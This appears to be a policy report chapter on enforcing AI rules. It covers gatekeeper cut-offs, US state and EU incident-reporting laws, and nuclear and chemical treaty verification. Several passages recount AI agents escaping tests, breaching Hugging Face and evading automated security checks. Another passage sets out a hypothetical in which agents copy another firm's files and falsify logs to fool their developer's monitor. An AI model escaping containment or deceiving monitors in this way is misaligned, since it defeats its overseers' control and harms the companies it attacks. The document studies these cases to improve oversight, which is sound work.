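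Expiring licences complicate joint approval, because a chip also stops when nobody renews its licence. If renewal needs four of the five signatures, any two parties can stop every chip by refusing to sign. A rule on joint approval therefore has to treat a refusal to renew as an enforcement action. When the parties disagree, the chips could keep running at reduced speed under the old licence until a fixed deadline for a decision. Rival states would find it even harder to agree on who holds the keys.

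### Clouds, app stores, payment firms and insurers

A company that provides something an AI system needs can cut the system off without any special chip. deVadoss would place enforcement with app stores and business marketplaces, cloud and AI platforms, payment and advertising firms, and insurers. Each could require a valid record before providing its service. The record would identify the AI system's exact configuration, include its claimed failure rate for a declared mix of tasks, and expire on a set date. Any change to the configuration would invalidate the record.

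These companies can act quickly, and some can see how customers use a system. Seeing actual use matters because a developer has a reason to declare mostly easy tasks if the auditor will test the declared mix. In deVadoss's simulations, developers whose true failure rate was over the limit had about a 0.2% chance of passing if they declared their tasks honestly and a 46% chance if they chose the most flattering declaration. A large enough penalty for differences between the declared mix and the platform's logs brought the chance back down to about 0.2%. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, and a platform that cannot see the tasks could not apply the penalty.

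An expiry date could also make liability clearer. deVadoss argues that if regulation requires the record, a developer that operates after the record expires has violated a duty set out in its own filing, and a court doesn't need to decide whether the developer acted reasonably. He compares the record to an aircraft's airworthiness certificate, which remains effective only while the aircraft is maintained according to the rules.

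The companies' incentives may not match the public interest. A cloud provider that earns billions from one AI developer has a strong reason to accept a doubtful record. A payment firm loses almost nothing by refusing a small developer, so it may refuse at the slightest doubt. If four companies each independently refuse 1% of honest customers by mistake, an honest developer that needs all four has a 3.9% chance of being refused by at least one. If they all rely on the same record, one clerical error can cut off the developer's hosting, income and insurance on the same day.

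Many of these companies also compete with the businesses they would judge. Google runs a certificate authority as well as Chrome, and the large cloud companies develop their own AI models. Google's dual role does not show that it treated Entrust unfairly, and Apple and Mozilla reached the same conclusion about Entrust. But outsiders could compare the decisions of several browsers and read the public incident reports, whereas a cloud company that refused a rival's record could keep its reasons private. deVadoss leaves open who would govern these gatekeepers and calls this the main institutional problem that remains.

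*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each AI agent under a person or company that is legally responsible for it, evaluating its actions against legal rules as it runs, and allowing its authority to be revoked as a "legal kill switch". Organisations would admit only registered agents, which would make many more of them relying parties. Whoever ran the registry would then have much the same power as the holder of a chip-licensing key. The paper lists the registry's governance among its open questions.

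The organisation that runs an agent can also keep control of cutting off its access. Blycha and colleagues describe a platform, announced by Nvidia in September 2026, that confines an agent to an isolated environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine it if it tries to leave. No outsider needs a key, so the risk of abuse is much smaller. However, the organisation can switch off the protection or set it too loosely, as OpenAI did with some safeguards in its hacking tests.

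If a law relies on private companies to enforce it, it should also limit how they do so. The law could require a company to state its reason for each refusal, give notice unless the danger is immediate, and restore service within a day once the developer produces a valid record. An independent body would hear appeals and could order temporary access while it decides. It would also need the companies' figures on refusals, including how many they later reversed, to check whether they treat competitors and small developers fairly.

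## What AI laws require after an incident report

A cloud company can cut off an AI developer within minutes, but most officials who receive incident reports under AI laws have no power to stop anything. California, New York and Illinois set deadlines for developers to report incidents. The recipient must review each report, but the laws set no deadline for the review and require no particular response. The European Union (EU) gives its regulator much stronger powers, including ordering a model off the market, but these powers may not cover a model that the developer has never released.

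The state entries in the table below come from the texts of the laws: *California SB 53* (2025), from the AGORA database of AI legislation; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The EU column covers the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has this risk.

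| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| What triggers a report | A "critical safety incident" | The same | The same | A "serious incident" |
| What starts the clock | "Discovering" the incident | Determining that one has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Undefined in the Act; under the code of practice, learning that the model was involved |
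| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | The same | None separate |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
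| What the recipient must do | Review the report; publish yearly totals | The same, and consider telling the attorney general | Review the report; publish yearly totals | No fixed step |
| What the recipient may do | Pass the report to other public bodies | Pass it on; write further rules | Pass it on; the attorney general may sue | Demand information, test the model, require measures, fine |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

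Of the three state reporting duties, only California's is in force as of December 2026. Many of the other duties in Illinois begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

### What counts as an incident

The three states share a definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this results in death or injury.
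- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behaviour do not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model that evades control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

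Deception is therefore the only kind of incident that a developer must report before it has caused harm. The theft of a model's weights, even the most capable model's, would not by itself be reportable in any of the three states. A developer could lose control of its agents 80 times without having to report it, provided that nobody was injured, the damage stayed well below $1 billion and the agents did not deceive the company. So the gap that California alleges between OpenAI's losses of control and its public reports may not breach the reporting duty, even if it is alarming.

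An office with a few specialists would learn little if it received as many reports as banks send to the US Treasury, which is a reason for such a narrow definition. But even a much broader definition might produce a few hundred reports a year, because only a handful of companies train models above the states' threshold of 10^26 operations.

The threshold leaves another gap, because a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations and the model escapes halfway through, after only 0.75 × 10^26. On a literal reading, the model is not yet a frontier model, and the developer does not have to report the escape.

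The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader in some ways and has no $1 billion minimum. It covers a single death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. However, the incident must have led to one of these harms, directly or indirectly, so the definition also leaves out most near misses.

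### When the clock starts

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it, but does not define "discovering." A guide for company lawyers published on Mondaq advises them to define it themselves. That is sensible advice for a company, but it lets the company choose when its own deadline starts.

Assuming OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face met the legal definition of a critical safety incident, the reporting deadline depends on what counts as discovery. If discovery means that an employee saw agents on the open internet, around 26 May, the report was due around 10 June, a month before the breach. If it means the alert of 27 June, the report was due on 12 July, during the breach. If OpenAI discovered the incident only when it recognised its own role on 20 July, the report was due on 4 August. A lawyer could argue for a later deadline on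 the grounds that a company discovers a critical safety incident only when it concludes that the event meets the legal definition.

Illinois avoids most of this by starting its 72 hours when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. New York's law has the same wording but adds "or" 72 hours from "a determination" that one has occurred, so a developer might claim the later deadline. A court would probably reject this, because a determination normally comes after a reasonable belief, and the earlier starting point would then never matter. The new office could settle the question with a one-line rule.

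All of these laws depend on the developer looking for problems. A company that never searches its logs learns no facts and forms no belief that would trigger its duties. None of the laws has an equivalent of the US export rule that requires a seller to inquire into a red flag.

Another weakness of the 24-hour deadline is that it may not cover a danger that has not yet caused harm. It applies only if a critical safety incident could soon kill or badly hurt somebody, and most critical safety incidents, by definition, have already caused harm. Suppose an agent has taken control of a chemical plant's safety system and no one has been hurt. Unless the agent deceived its own developer, this may not yet be a critical safety incident, so the duty to warn does not clearly apply. A legal deadline is meant to cover developers that would not warn the plant voluntarily, though most surely would.

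A short deadline also produces a thin report. After 72 hours, the developer may know which model was involved but not how it got out. All three states let the developer amend its report when it learns more, but none requires it to. A developer could send three accurate sentences within 72 hours and nothing afterwards. New York can fix this without new legislation, because its office may consider requiring information after an incident.

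### Who reads the report and who sues

In each state, only the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue for the penalties in the table, but in California and New York the incident report goes to someone else.

California's Office of Emergency Services mostly coordinates responses to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. When SB 53 took effect, the office had not yet released its official reporting system, according to Mondaq, though its website gave a contact for reports. The office must review every report from a developer. It has no power under SB 53 to demand logs, question staff, test a model or order anyone to do anything. It may choose to pass a report to other state agencies or the federal government, but it must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security.

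New York gives its office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), more authority and resources. According to the law firm Davis Polk, DIGIT will administer the act and enforce some provisions itself, while the attorney general enforces others. The Ukrainian financial news site Finance.ua reports that the state has budgeted $10.4 million to implement the act and that the office's first hire, Mark Gilman, was general counsel of a company that specialises in AI compliance. Large frontier developers must share the costs of administering the act. If eight of them split the $10.4 million equally, each would pay $1.3 million a year, more than the maximum penalty for a first violation.

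Separating the reader from the prosecutor has some advantages. A developer may be more candid with an office that cannot sue it, much as it may be more candid with an auditor that does not report to the state. Technical staff can also ask for clarification without each question becoming part of a lawsuit. The disadvantage is an extra step at which a case can stall. Suppose developers report 90% of incidents, the office recognises the seriousness of 80% of those and passes 70% of these on. The attorney general then hears about

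0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 50%

of incidents. Illinois removes the last step by requiring developers to report to the agency and the attorney general at the same time. In the example, that raises the share to at least 72%. It costs nothing but a second email address, and New York and California could copy it.

Employees can also report problems. In California and Illinois, a developer may not punish staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the attorney general about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also let these staff raise concerns anonymously inside the company, send anyone who does so a monthly update on its investigation, and share the disclosures and responses with directors each quarter. The monthly update is the closest any of these laws comes to a deadline for following up a flag. It is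 a good idea, but an engineer who raised a concern on the day of OpenAI's June alert could have waited until two weeks after the Hugging Face breach for an answer.

### New York's enforcement unit

On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) places it in her office's Economic Justice Division, where it will work closely with the bureau that handles internet and technology cases. The unit will lead her enforcement of the RAISE Act, propose policy and give technical help to other investigations.

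The ASSET Unit should make James's office better at recognising violations than New York City was with its AI hiring law, but it will start with little capacity. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports in late November that James was still hiring the unit's lawyers, five weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect. The unit's remit also extends well beyond frontier models. According to PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight*, it will police chatbot operators and other businesses whose use of AI may break state law. Chatbots and online scams affect many more New Yorkers, so they could easily take up most of the unit's time.

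The unit will also depend on information from others. DIGIT must consider passing incident reports to the attorney general but may decide against it. Unlike the California and Illinois laws, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. In September, James partly filled that gap by asking AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* describes a confidential portal for these reports and lists laws she can already use, including a state data security law and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking. She could therefore pursue an intrusion by AI agents even if it was not a critical safety incident.

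### What the penalties punish

Under the state laws, the attorney general can sue a developer for failing to report a critical safety incident, making materially false or misleading statements about risk, failing to publish required documents, or breaking its own safety framework. The incident itself is not a violation, so a developer whose model injures someone can comply with the reporting law by reporting the injury on time, though the victim may still sue under other laws.

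The duty to follow a published framework could be the most powerful part of these laws. The framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents and manages risks from internal use of its models. The attorney general can enforce a promise to stop a test within 30 minutes of an unexplained alert, but has much less to enforce if the developer promises only to "respond appropriately". Specific promises therefore expose a developer to more enforcement, which gives it a reason to be vague. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles these matters, which should limit this effect if it is enforced.

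All frontier developers must report incidents, but the penalties apply only to large ones, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue. Revenue is a poor measure of how much harm a model can do. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sold little could train a frontier model, conceal an injury and owe no penalty under any of the three acts.

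The penalties are small for the companies that face them. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 17 hours. If delaying a report until a customer signed would save a $50 million contract, the developer would gain from the delay even if it were certain to pay a $1 million penalty. The fines alone will rarely change such a decision, though the attorney general might count several violations, and exposure could cost the company more than the fine.

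New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any fees owed. Registration resembles a licence, but neither act lets officials revoke it when a developer's model has escaped. The requirement may be more useful for reaching developers quickly, because each must name three people whom officials can contact.

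### From a report to a fine in the EU

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines:

| Incident | Initial report due |
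|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. It is reasonable to allow longer for a death than for a stolen model, because it can take time to establish that a model contributed to a death, whereas a thief can use stolen weights at once. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must update its report at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The later reports fill the gaps in thin early ones, and the AI Office can use the final report to judge whether to close the case.

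A developer that has not signed the code must still meet the Act's duties, but it can argue about what "undue delay" means. Meta declined to sign when the code appeared, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these deadlines.

A case can then go through the following steps, though the Commission need not use them all:

1. **Report or alert.** The AI Office receives an incident report. Alternatively, a scientific panel of independent experts sends it a "qualified alert", with reasons, because it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The panel does not need to wait for the developer to admit anything.
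2. **Request for information.** Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the developer's safety documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. It sets the time limit and can fine the developer for a false or incomplete answer.
3. **Evaluation.** Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
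4. **Required measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.
5. **Fine.** Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that breaks its duties, withholds information, refuses access or ignores a required measure. It must first send its preliminary findings and let the developer respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

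A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and the limit is higher for larger companies. The €600 million is roughly 200 times the maximum that New York or Illinois can impose for one repeat violation.

The procedure covers most of what a binding response needs, including a named authority, a graded list of measures and independent review. However, the Act sets no deadline for the Commission to answer an incident report or begin an evaluation. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it demands access or measures, and if the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make these binding and end the case. This is a sensible way to settle a moderate problem, but a developer could use the dialogue to delay enforcement.

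In an emergency, the Commission could arguably order a withdrawal without an evaluation. The Act requires an evaluation before the Commission orders a developer to reduce a systemic risk, but it does not expressly require one before a withdrawal order. A developer would probably challenge such an order as disproportionate, and it is unclear how the court would decide.

Developers have had to report since August 2025, but the Commission could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. For models already on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

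The Act has separate duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety components. National authorities will do most of the enforcement. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until these duties apply, someone harmed by an AI hiring tool cannot rely on the Act's high-risk rules, even though the Commission can already investigate the model the tool runs on.

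### An escape during internal testing

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model that it trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. On 5 April 2027, its agents leave the test environment and copy files from another company. They falsify their logs so that the developer's monitor reports nothing unusual. On 8 April, staff work out what happened. Nobody is hurt, and the other company spends $20 million on repairs.

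The state laws cover unreleased models, and their report forms include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. Nobody has died or been injured, and the damage is 2% of the $1 billion threshold, so the incident could qualify only as deception. The agents misled the developer's monitor, and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests probably does not apply. Whether the incident qualifies then depends on whether the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer makes this judgement first and has an obvious interest in deciding that it does not.

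The Hugging Face case raises the same question. According to The Next Web, METR and Redwood found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding humans. One could argue that the legislators meant to cover a model that hides from monitors while it attacks another company. OpenAI could answer that the agents were mostly trying to do well on a test and that their reasoning showed this openly. Both arguments are reasonable, and a reporting duty that allows both is too vague for the incident where it is most needed.

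| | Must the developer report? | Could officials order the test to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk; by 23 April, counting from 8 April | Not under SB 53 |
| New York | The same condition, and the model must be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; by 11 April | Not under the RAISE Act |
| Illinois | The same condition as in California; by 11 April | Not under SB 315 |
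| EU | Probably not, if the model is unrelated to any on the market | Probably not |

New York's extra condition could exclude a model that a company builds and tests entirely in another state, but the act probably applies if part of the research team works in New York.

It is unclear whether EU law required a report. The Next Web points out that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, and the Act excludes research and testing before that point. But Commission guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large initial training run as part of the same model's life cycle. If the research model is a further-trained version of one that customers already use, the Commission could argue that the duty to report applies. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part in the July attack, and if it was on the EU market at the time, its involvement might have been reportable even if the research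 model's was not. The harm would still have to meet the EU's definition.

Even where the Commission has jurisdiction, withdrawing a model from the market does not stop the developer from testing it internally. The Commission might require the developer to reduce the risk by changing how it runs tests, but the Act was not written with internal testing in mind.

The duty to report would be much clearer if the attack disabled a hospital's computers and a patient was injured. The developer would then have lost control of a model and caused bodily injury, so it would have to report in all three states, and within 24 hours if more patients were in imminent danger. These acts still would not let officials order the developer to stop.

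A state could ask a court to stop the test under general laws on unfair business practices or public nuisance, as California has asked in its case against OpenAI. Courts can act within days in an emergency, but the state has to know about the danger and produce evidence. California filed its case 118 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. The emergency shutdown power that California's experts proposed in November would let the state act without going to court first, but the state would still have to learn of the danger in time, and in this example it might never receive a report.

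The state would also get some information about internal risks from large developers, which must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. In California, a developer can set a different "reasonable" schedule by writing to the office, whereas New York and Illinois must agree to the change. A summary that arrives in July could help officials ask better questions about the next test, but it would be too late to help the company whose files the agents took in April.

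### Enforcement so far

State officials have responded to the 2026 incidents mainly with general powers. The Next Web reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, weeks after 15 states told the company to preserve its documents. Preserving evidence was the right first step, though the states took it about two months after OpenAI staff first saw agents on the open internet. According to Legal 500, a few states have sued or are considering suing over agents that entered other organisations' websites, generally under broad consumer protection laws.

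Consumer laws are flexible and already in force. They also let courts order a company to change its practices, while the penalties in the frontier AI acts are only monetary. But consumer laws were not designed for an agent that escapes from a test. The clearest claim is usually that a company misled its customers about safety, so a developer that promised nothing may be harder to sue than one that broke its safety promises.

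Federal action has been less direct. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety*, the task force was to argue that such laws interfere with interstate commerce or free speech, and the order threatened to withhold federal funds from states with onerous rules. Unlike an act of Congress, an executive order cannot override state law. The threat did not stop New York, which finalised the RAISE Act three months after the order, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* recounts, or Illinois, which enacted its law in July.

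Federal investigators became more active after the Hugging Face breach. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI. At the end of that month, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Neither investigation creates an ongoing duty for developers to report incidents.

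Congress has considered a stronger law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would prohibit developers from releasing an advanced model unless they take part in a federal testing programme. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, so a 30-day violation would cost at least 30 times California's maximum penalty for a single violation. Bills that have not passed will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Crowell & Moring says the incoming majorities have promised federal AI legislation.

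All three states allow a developer to follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's own, if officials designate one. New York would still receive a copy of each federal report when it is filed, and Illinois would accept only a federal scheme that also required independent audits. Congress could also override the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If Congress blocked state reporting duties before creating its own, officials would have to rely on voluntary disclosure, whistleblowers and the press.

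### Reporting first, rules later

Supporters of these laws see reporting as a way to learn enough to write better rules later, and do not claim that a report will stop an incident. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on carrying out SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, but leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check.

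Think tanks with different politics support this argument. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly presents SB 53 as a way to build evidence without freezing a valuable technology. These are good reasons to begin with reporting. Detailed rules written in 2023 would probably have covered chatbots but missed agents that break out of tests.

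But reporting produces evidence only if developers have to report the right events. Suppose developers lose control of their agents 80 times a year, and one loss in 1,000 causes an injury. Under the injury test, the chance that the state receives no report at all in a year is

0.999^80 ≈ 92%.

Officials could easily mistake the lack of reports for safety. If developers had to report every loss of control, officials would receive about 80 reports. A rise to 120 the next year would be too large to dismiss as chance, and officials could investigate before anyone was injured. Singer and colleagues recognise part of the problem, since they say California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One member of their writing group now works at the office that receives the reports, which suggests that the state is hiring people who understand the question.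 Another has joined Anthropic, and one of their advisers has joined OpenAI, so the companies are hiring from the same small group.

The states also exempt incident reports from public records laws, and their yearly summaries contain only anonymous totals. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of an escape could help someone repeat it. But there are so few frontier developers that officials may have to remove almost everything useful to keep a company anonymous. Researchers learned much more from OpenAI's own technical report on the July breach than they are likely to learn from the yearly summaries.

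California's first yearly summary is due from January 2027. By then, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It does not have to review the definition of "critical safety incident", which most needs attention. The yearly reports in New York and Illinois must include any recommended changes to the law as a whole. New York's office can also add reporting requirements itself where they would improve safety and transparency. It could probably use this power to require developers to report each year how often they lost control of a model, including cases where nobody was hurt.

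## How suspected violations are handled between states

California can take OpenAI to court, but no court or regulator can force a foreign government to open a secret data centre. Most steps in enforcing a treaty require the accused state's consent, and if it refuses, enforcement depends on other states' willingness to penalise it. Nuclear and chemical arms control have had procedures for handling suspected violations for decades, and the most detailed draft of an AI treaty borrows from both.

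### From a missing kilogram to the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states which have promised not to build nuclear weapons keep that promise. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they count, weigh and film. At plants that process material in bulk, they calculate the "material unaccounted for":

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

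With perfect measurements and no theft, the difference between a plant's recorded and measured plutonium would be zero. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with a standard deviation of 1%. The yearly difference then has a standard deviation of 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. A difference of several bombs' worth could be measurement error, and a difference of zero would not rule out theft. Inspectors therefore take stock more than once a year and also use seals and cameras.

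A discrepancy that the inspectors cannot resolve goes through up to five steps:

1. The inspectors ask the state to explain. Most cases end here, with a corrected record or a recount.
2. If the answers are inadequate, the IAEA can request a special inspection, which may cover places the state never declared. The state has to agree to the access.
3. If the state refuses, the director general reports to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states. The Board can call on the state to act without delay.
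4. The Board votes on a finding by simple majority, and no member has a veto. It can find that the state has broken its obligations, or only that the IAEA cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons.
5. The Board reports the case to the United Nations (UN) Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. This takes nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

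The Board can act if the IAEA cannot verify that a state isn't building a bomb, even without proof that it is. This puts the burden of explanation on the state. The rules set no deadline for any of these steps. The IAEA's statute gives a state "a reasonable time" to correct a violation, and the Board decides how long that is.

The IAEA made its most forceful use of special inspection in North Korea. In February 1993 it demanded access to two sites that it suspected held evidence of undeclared plutonium production. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The Board reported the case to the Security Council on 1 April, only seven weeks after the demand. This speed made little difference because the Council imposed no sanctions in response. Diplomats spent the next decade negotiating deals that eventually collapsed, and the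 Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

### Detection goals and the time needed for a bomb

The IAEA sets its detection goals by estimating how long a state would need to turn each type of material into the metal parts of a weapon:

| Material | Amount that matters | Time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
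| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

Under the earlier condition, a response prevents the harm only if D + R < H, where D is the detection delay, R the response time and H the time the violation needs. For metal, D alone can be three times H. Even for low-enriched uranium, a violation detected on the last day the goal allows leaves no time to respond. The goals are more defensible than this suggests, because a working weapon also needs a design, explosives and perhaps a test, and inspectors often visit sensitive plants more frequently than the goals require. However, the goals cover only detection, and the IAEA has no matching goal for the response.

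Negotiators can also increase H. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its uranium stock and its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The limits were meant to ensure that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. That time shrank after the deal broke down, and in May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated it at probably less than a week.

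### Iran from 2002 to 2025

Iran's case went through the IAEA's procedure twice:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2002 | An Iranian opposition group reveals undeclared nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak |
| November 2003 | The IAEA reports that Iran has concealed nuclear work for 18 years; the Board criticises Iran but does not refer the case |
| 24 September 2005 | The Board finds non-compliance, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions |
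| 4 February 2006 | The Board votes to report Iran to the Security Council |
| 23 December 2006 | The Council imposes its first sanctions |
| January 2016 | The sanctions end under the 2015 deal |
| May 2018 | The United States leaves the deal; Iran begins to exceed its limits the next year |
| February 2019 | Inspectors take samples at an undeclared warehouse near Tehran and later find uranium particles in them |
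| 12 June 2025 | The Board finds non-compliance again, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions |
| 28 August 2025 | France, Germany and the United Kingdom start the process for restoring UN sanctions |
| 28 September 2025 | The sanctions return |

The first case took more than three years from the revelation to a finding, and another 15 months to sanctions. Part of this delay was deliberate, because European governments held back a referral while they negotiated. In return, Iran suspended enrichment for much of that time. The threat of referral may have been more effective than the referral itself, because Iran resumed enrichment and reduced inspectors' access in early 2006, after the Board voted. It had installed about 19,000 centrifuges by 2013, despite four rounds of UN sanctions.

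The second case took more than six years to reach a finding. Inspectors wanted to know where the uranium particles had come from, and the IAEA did not consider Iran's explanations credible. The Board based its finding on Iran's failure to cooperate fully over undeclared sites, so it did not need to decide whether Iran was building a weapon at the time. The Board again postponed a report to the Security Council.

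The sanctions returned by another route, known as "snapback", which the Security Council had created when it endorsed the 2015 deal. A party to the deal could notify the Council of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member can normally veto sanctions, but here it could only veto the resolution that would stop them from returning. No veto was needed, because the resolution received only four of the nine votes required to pass.

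Snapback took a month, while the ordinary route had taken more than four years. The main difference was that governments had agreed in 2015 that a later deadlock would restore sanctions rather than block them. Even so, sanctions work only as far as states apply them, and Russia and China refused to recognise the restored ones.

### An inspection that 31 votes can stop

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets tighter limits on an accused state's ability to delay. A member that doubts another's compliance can ask it for clarification, and the other must answer within ten days. If the first state is not satisfied, it can ask the convention's 41-member Executive Council to obtain a better answer. The Council must pass the request on within 24 hours, and the accused state has another ten days to answer.

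A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all Council members (31 of the 41) vote against it within 12 hours because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The accused state's allies can therefore rarely stop an inspection.

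The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, and must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. That can give it five days to clean up, though inspectors can watch the exits for most of this time and some chemicals leave traces that are hard to remove. The state may also protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment and logging off computers. An AI treaty could not let states log off the computers, because the evidence would be on them.

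No state has requested a challenge inspection. One likely reason is that the accuser might have to reveal how it got its information. The accuser might also provoke a demand to inspect its own sites. And an inspection that finds nothing can be worse for the accuser than no inspection. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a site is illegal, but after five days of cleaning, inspectors would find proof at an illegal site only half the time. There is then a 60% chance that they find nothing. If they found nothing, the government should still be 67% sure that the site is illegal, but the accused would tell the world that inspectors had cleared it.

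States have used less confrontational methods. In 2021, 45 members put questions to Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia met the ten-day deadline, but its reply settled nothing because it mainly denied the accusation and asked questions in return. In Syria, special investigation teams blamed the government for several chemical attacks, and members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, four years after the earliest attacks in the teams' findings. The threat of a challenge inspection may deter violations without anyone using it, but that threat is probably weakening because no government has carried it out since 1997.

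### The draft AI agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty with deadlines for many of these steps in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign such a treaty, and they describe their numbers as guesses.

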